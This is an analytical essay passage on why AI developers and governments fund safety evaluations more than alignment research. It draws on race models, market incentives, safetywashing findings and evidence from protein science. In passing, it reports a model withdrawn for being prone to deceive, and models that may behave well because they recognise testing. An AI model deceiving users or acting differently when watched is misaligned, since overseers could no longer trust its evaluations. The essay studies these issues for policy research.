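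The calculation changes if the result also improves the developer's own product. Suppose the improvement is worth another 7, but only while rivals lack it. A developer that keeps the result secret then gains 11 from spending 10, so it will fund the work, but the other four together miss out on the 16 they would have gained from publication. If all five do the same work in secret, the advantage disappears and each has spent 10 on something worth 4. But if the improvement works only on the developer's own models, the developer can publish the result and still gain more than it spent.

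A government could pay for the research, since it can count benefits to more than one company. But rivalry between states can lead it to reject a worthwhile investment. If only two of the five developers are in its country and it ignores benefits to the others, it counts a benefit of only 8, which is less than the cost.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, suspects that companies do too little exploratory safety research because the costs come early and competitors can easily use the results. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes a similar argument about training data that make models safer.

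If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to neglect research that rivals can copy, and to fund it more readily when others share the cost. Consistent with this, companies neglect safety by design, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft fund the Alignment Project jointly with governments. The explanation fits less well with the many interpretability papers that companies publish, unless the papers' value in recruiting staff covers the cost of the research.

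However, a good testing method is also a shared good. Any developer can use the evaluation guide that the governments' network published, and only the results of testing one's own model are private. Being a shared good may therefore explain low spending on alignment research, but it doesn't explain why evaluations attract more.

### An answer by the deadline

Once it had built the range, the UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. Officials and managers who have to make a decision next month can use a result that comes that quickly, whereas a research programme on honest models may take years.

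If this is right, quick tests of every kind, including tests for deception, will do well, and research will get a larger share of attention when decision-makers have more time. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment evaluations fits this prediction, as do the requests in RAND's crisis exercises. But teams in Intelligence Rising had about a decade of game time and still postponed safety research and rarely asked for audits.

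Deadlines can also undermine testing. Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed their dangerous-capability evaluations or ran them only after releasing the model. A company in a hurry will prefer a quick test to a slow research programme, but it may prefer to skip testing altogether.

### Skills and access

Governments already had measurement agencies, cyberdefence centres and experts on biological weapons before language models became a concern, but few governments could train a frontier model. Companies have the models, computing power and training records that help with alignment research. Even without a race, governments would therefore probably test for security risks and companies would probably work on alignment.

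The joint work of the network of national institutes is nearly all about measurement, and racing can't be the whole reason. The members include Canada, Singapore and Kenya, none of which is likely to build the most capable model before the United States or China. However, the smaller institutes may have copied the British and American ones.

But a ministry's skills limit the work it can do itself much more than the work it can pay others to do. Britain's alignment grants go to outside teams, and most of China's leading safety research groups are at universities. So skills better explain how governments use their own staff than how they divide their research budgets.

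### Fear of a rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of why racing teams cut safety. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

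Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. The number *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and the teams settle at that level, or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with *µ*, because skill then matters more than cutting safety.

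Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With *µ* set to 1, they produce these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

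In every row, teams are safest when capabilities are unknown. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its AI has a 30% chance of succeeding. The leader therefore takes more risk when its rival is close. Evaluations matter here because tests of a rival's models show how capable it is. An estimate that China is eight months behind might calm American officials, while an estimate of two weeks might alarm them.

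The model treats all safety work as a single activity that slows a team down. It therefore predicts less care in a close race, but no preference for evaluations over alignment research. For rivalry to create that preference, fear has to change the questions people ask. An official who worries about China wants to know whose AI systems are better, which a capability evaluation can show and research on honesty can't.

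The American record fits the idea that rivalry draws attention to evaluations. CAISI has to assess Chinese models, and its 2027 budget request mentions dominance over foreign competitors. Participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise wanted the same kind of assessment. Rivalry is a poor explanation for the European officials in RAND's other exercises, who wanted independent tests because they distrusted a company their own government had funded.

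History also suggests that an arms race need not weaken safety rules. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of using a supposed race with China to justify lower safety standards. They contrast these developers with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. During the nuclear arms race, Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people.

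Rivalry can even be a reason to put more effort into safety. RAND's Brian Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that the winner will be whoever keeps the most benefit after subtracting the harm from accidents. A country that reaches advanced AI second but manages it better could overtake the first. His argument supports work on resilience and careful use more directly than research on training models.

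### When cooperation is stable

States that fear each other might still agree to slow down. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. The prospect of decisive new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first make the outcome worse. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

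An earlier RAND model shows how large such a shared danger has to be. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, *c*, for the added risk of catastrophe. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival has a chance *x* of being first, which is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival pays when

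(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, so the left side is 24. If the shared cost is 20, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and each can expect 40, compared with 60 if both were careful. If the cost is 30, neither gains by accelerating alone, so mutual caution is stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slows down alone still bears the cost and is less likely to come first. The countries then need a way to convince each other that they are being careful.

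In this model, partly successful alignment research can leave countries worse off. If it lowers the shared cost from 30 to 20, an agreement worth 60 to each country is no longer stable, and they end up in a race worth 40 to each. But if they were already racing, the same research raises each country's payoff from 30 to 40.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*. If each country sticks to one strategy, mutual caution is stable when

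((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

Here *C* is what a country earns per round while both are careful, and *F* is what it earns by accelerating alone. In the example with a cost of 20, careful development must earn at least 0.4 more per round if *p* is 0.9, but at least 4 more if *p* is 0.5. Agreements therefore become harder to keep as AGI gets closer. Unlike in Root's model, repeated play can help here, because a country can accelerate in later rounds to punish a rival that breaks an agreement, provided it can detect the breach.

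Neither model distinguishes between evaluations and alignment research. Both suggest that a shared understanding of the danger would help, and alignment evaluations could provide some of it if both governments trusted the results.

### Safety that customers pay for

A company has a reason to pay for alignment research that makes its product usable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that buy access to one company's language model. For example, travel agencies might use the model to run a customer service chatbot, which sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. An agency that trains this fault out has lower costs and can take business from its competitors. As a result, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

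The company that supplies the AI model may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't capture all the benefit to the agencies. Tsoy's analysis covers ordinary errors but not catastrophic risks.

The commercial incentive is much weaker for catastrophic risks. Trout points out that a company that stopped models from making things up would gain a large advantage, since unreliability keeps cautious customers away. Preventing a rare disaster brings no reliable reward, especially to a start-up that must increase revenue quickly. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

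If profit drives companies' choice of research, they will do a lot of alignment work on present models and much less on future ones. Their papers on fine-tuning and human feedback fit this prediction, and so does the end of OpenAI's superalignment team. The team's earlier experiment on supervising more capable models fits less well, since it had no immediate use in a product.

Problems that seem distant can also become current ones. A model that deceived its supervisors was mostly a theoretical worry in 2023, but by 2026 it could be a product that OpenAI decided not to sell. Companies may do more of the neglected research as the dangers become commercial problems, but perhaps only after a serious incident. This explanation fits the companies' record better than the other five because it accounts for both the alignment research they do and much of what they neglect.

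### The options put before officials

Officials can only choose options they have thought of or heard about. In the PolicyCast experiment, merely naming an action made simulated actors about seven times as likely to adopt it. If real officials respond similarly, priorities should change when someone influential makes a new proposal, even if the rivalry stays the same.

Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI companies and safety organisations now supply much of what officials hear because governments have not agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable. These groups have also brought terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" into AI policy, with weaker meanings than safety engineers give them. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute and strongly oppose the use of current models in weapons and critical infrastructure, but one can accept that industry shapes the vocabulary without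 sharing all their views on military AI.

Companies and safety organisations also propose alignment research, however. Research that nobody proposes probably has little chance of becoming a priority, but a proposal alone is not enough. The Singapore Consensus put a detailed alignment agenda before governments, but the network of institutes kept working on measurement. The American AI Action Plan recommended research on interpretability and control but gave its research programme no budget.

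### The case for testing first

Governments and companies may be right to put evaluations first. Developers can't fix a fault they haven't found, and OpenAI learned from tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deception than earlier models. Without such tests, researchers would also struggle to tell whether a new training method had worked.

Test results are also easier to act on than general warnings, for instance through a company's frontier safety framework. Buyers can use them too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies invest too little in safety when customers can't tell how safe a product is. A published evaluation could therefore make alignment research more profitable.

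States need tests to check agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that evaluating another country's systems could build trust that everyone is keeping a promise to develop AI slowly. Such tests measure progress more directly than a limit on computing power does. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country accelerates if it believes its rival will, so this reassurance could be very valuable.

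That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which information about rivals raises the risk, but the teams in that model can't make agreements. Even with the same benchmark, testing whether a rival has kept a promise may slow a race, while testing who is ahead may speed it up.

The main reply to this defence is that tests don't fix the problems they find. An evaluator can show that a model deceives its users, but somebody else has to find out how to train one that doesn't. A government that keeps improving its tests may measure a problem more and more precisely while nobody solves it.

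Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

Misalignment is even harder to rule out, because a model that behaves well may have recognised that it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart add that a powerful misaligned model could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use, before anyone runs the final tests. They still consider evaluations valuable, but not the main way to make AI safe.

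The case for funding evaluations is strongest when each fault they find leads to alignment research on how to fix it. It does not justify funding tests for years while leaving the fixes to someone else.

### Safetywashing

Some tests presented as measures of safety mostly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

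A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety. For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
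| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. A developer could train a larger model, report higher scores on those benchmarks and present the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. This need not be deliberate. Researchers who want safety grants also have a reason to describe ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

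The finding weakens the case for some alignment work more than the case for dangerous-capability tests. Scores on human-preference benchmarks, which many people use to measure alignment, tracked capability closely. Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge fell as capability rose, so a company can't improve them just by building a better model.

A safety property can be real even when the correlation is high. Better models may truly repeat fewer misconceptions, for example. In that case the problem will shrink as models improve, and Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that won't. They also call the theory behind much alignment research counterproductive. Their correlations can't establish this, because an alignment problem can be real even if the test for it is bad.

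Newer tests of behaviour seem less tied to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on the scale above) between models' general quality and their tendency to act safely. But a test that avoids this problem can still be hard to interpret. *Safety, or Just Capability* (Wang, 2026) compared three safety benchmarks for AI agents and found that they ranked the same 18 models differently. On one benchmark, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of 21 real models.

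*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that the scoring method changed safety estimates more than the choice of questions did. The five benchmarks it examined worked reasonably well for concrete harms but poorly where the right answer depended on values or context. Spending on evaluations may therefore produce many more scores without much more knowledge about which model is safe.

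### Did competition cause the pattern?

There is little direct evidence on whether competition shifts effort from alignment research to evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that there were no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

The best causal evidence comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which a public database scores on objective measures of quality. They used what scientists knew about a protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compared proteins near the top and bottom of that scale. Proteins near the top were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

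To test whether the drop in quality arose because promising proteins are more difficult, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose task is to map many different proteins and who care less about publishing first. Difficulty would have caused the same drop in these groups, but theirs was smaller. In a separate survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

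This is good evidence that competition makes researchers less careful, but it fits badly with the idea that competition favours evaluations. If AI developers behave like these scientists, a closer race should lead to less testing, much as in the rushed evaluations that Trout describes. Any preference for testing would then have to come from something else, such as governments, customers or a company's own release rules.

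Comparisons within AI provide weaker evidence, and their results conflict. Silva and Oduro counted nearly 70 times as many papers on interpretability as on dangerous-capability evaluations accepted at academic conferences, which are under less commercial pressure than frontier companies. This is consistent with competition favouring tests, but academics also have less access to unreleased models, and companies publish many of their tests outside these conferences. In a study of companies and universities, Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on alignment as well as testing, which does not suggest that competition drove out alignment work.

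The American institute's tasks changed between 2023 and 2025. Rivalry seems to have given its evaluations a new purpose without displacing much alignment work, but this is uncertain, because a new administration took office in between and could also explain the change.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of competition on the choice between agendas. Researchers could make a better one if companies published monthly figures for the people and chips they assign to each agenda. After a company unexpectedly released a stronger model, researchers could compare how its direct competitors and companies that sell something else reallocated staff and chips. If only the direct competitors moved staff from alignment research to capability tests, competition would be the likely cause.
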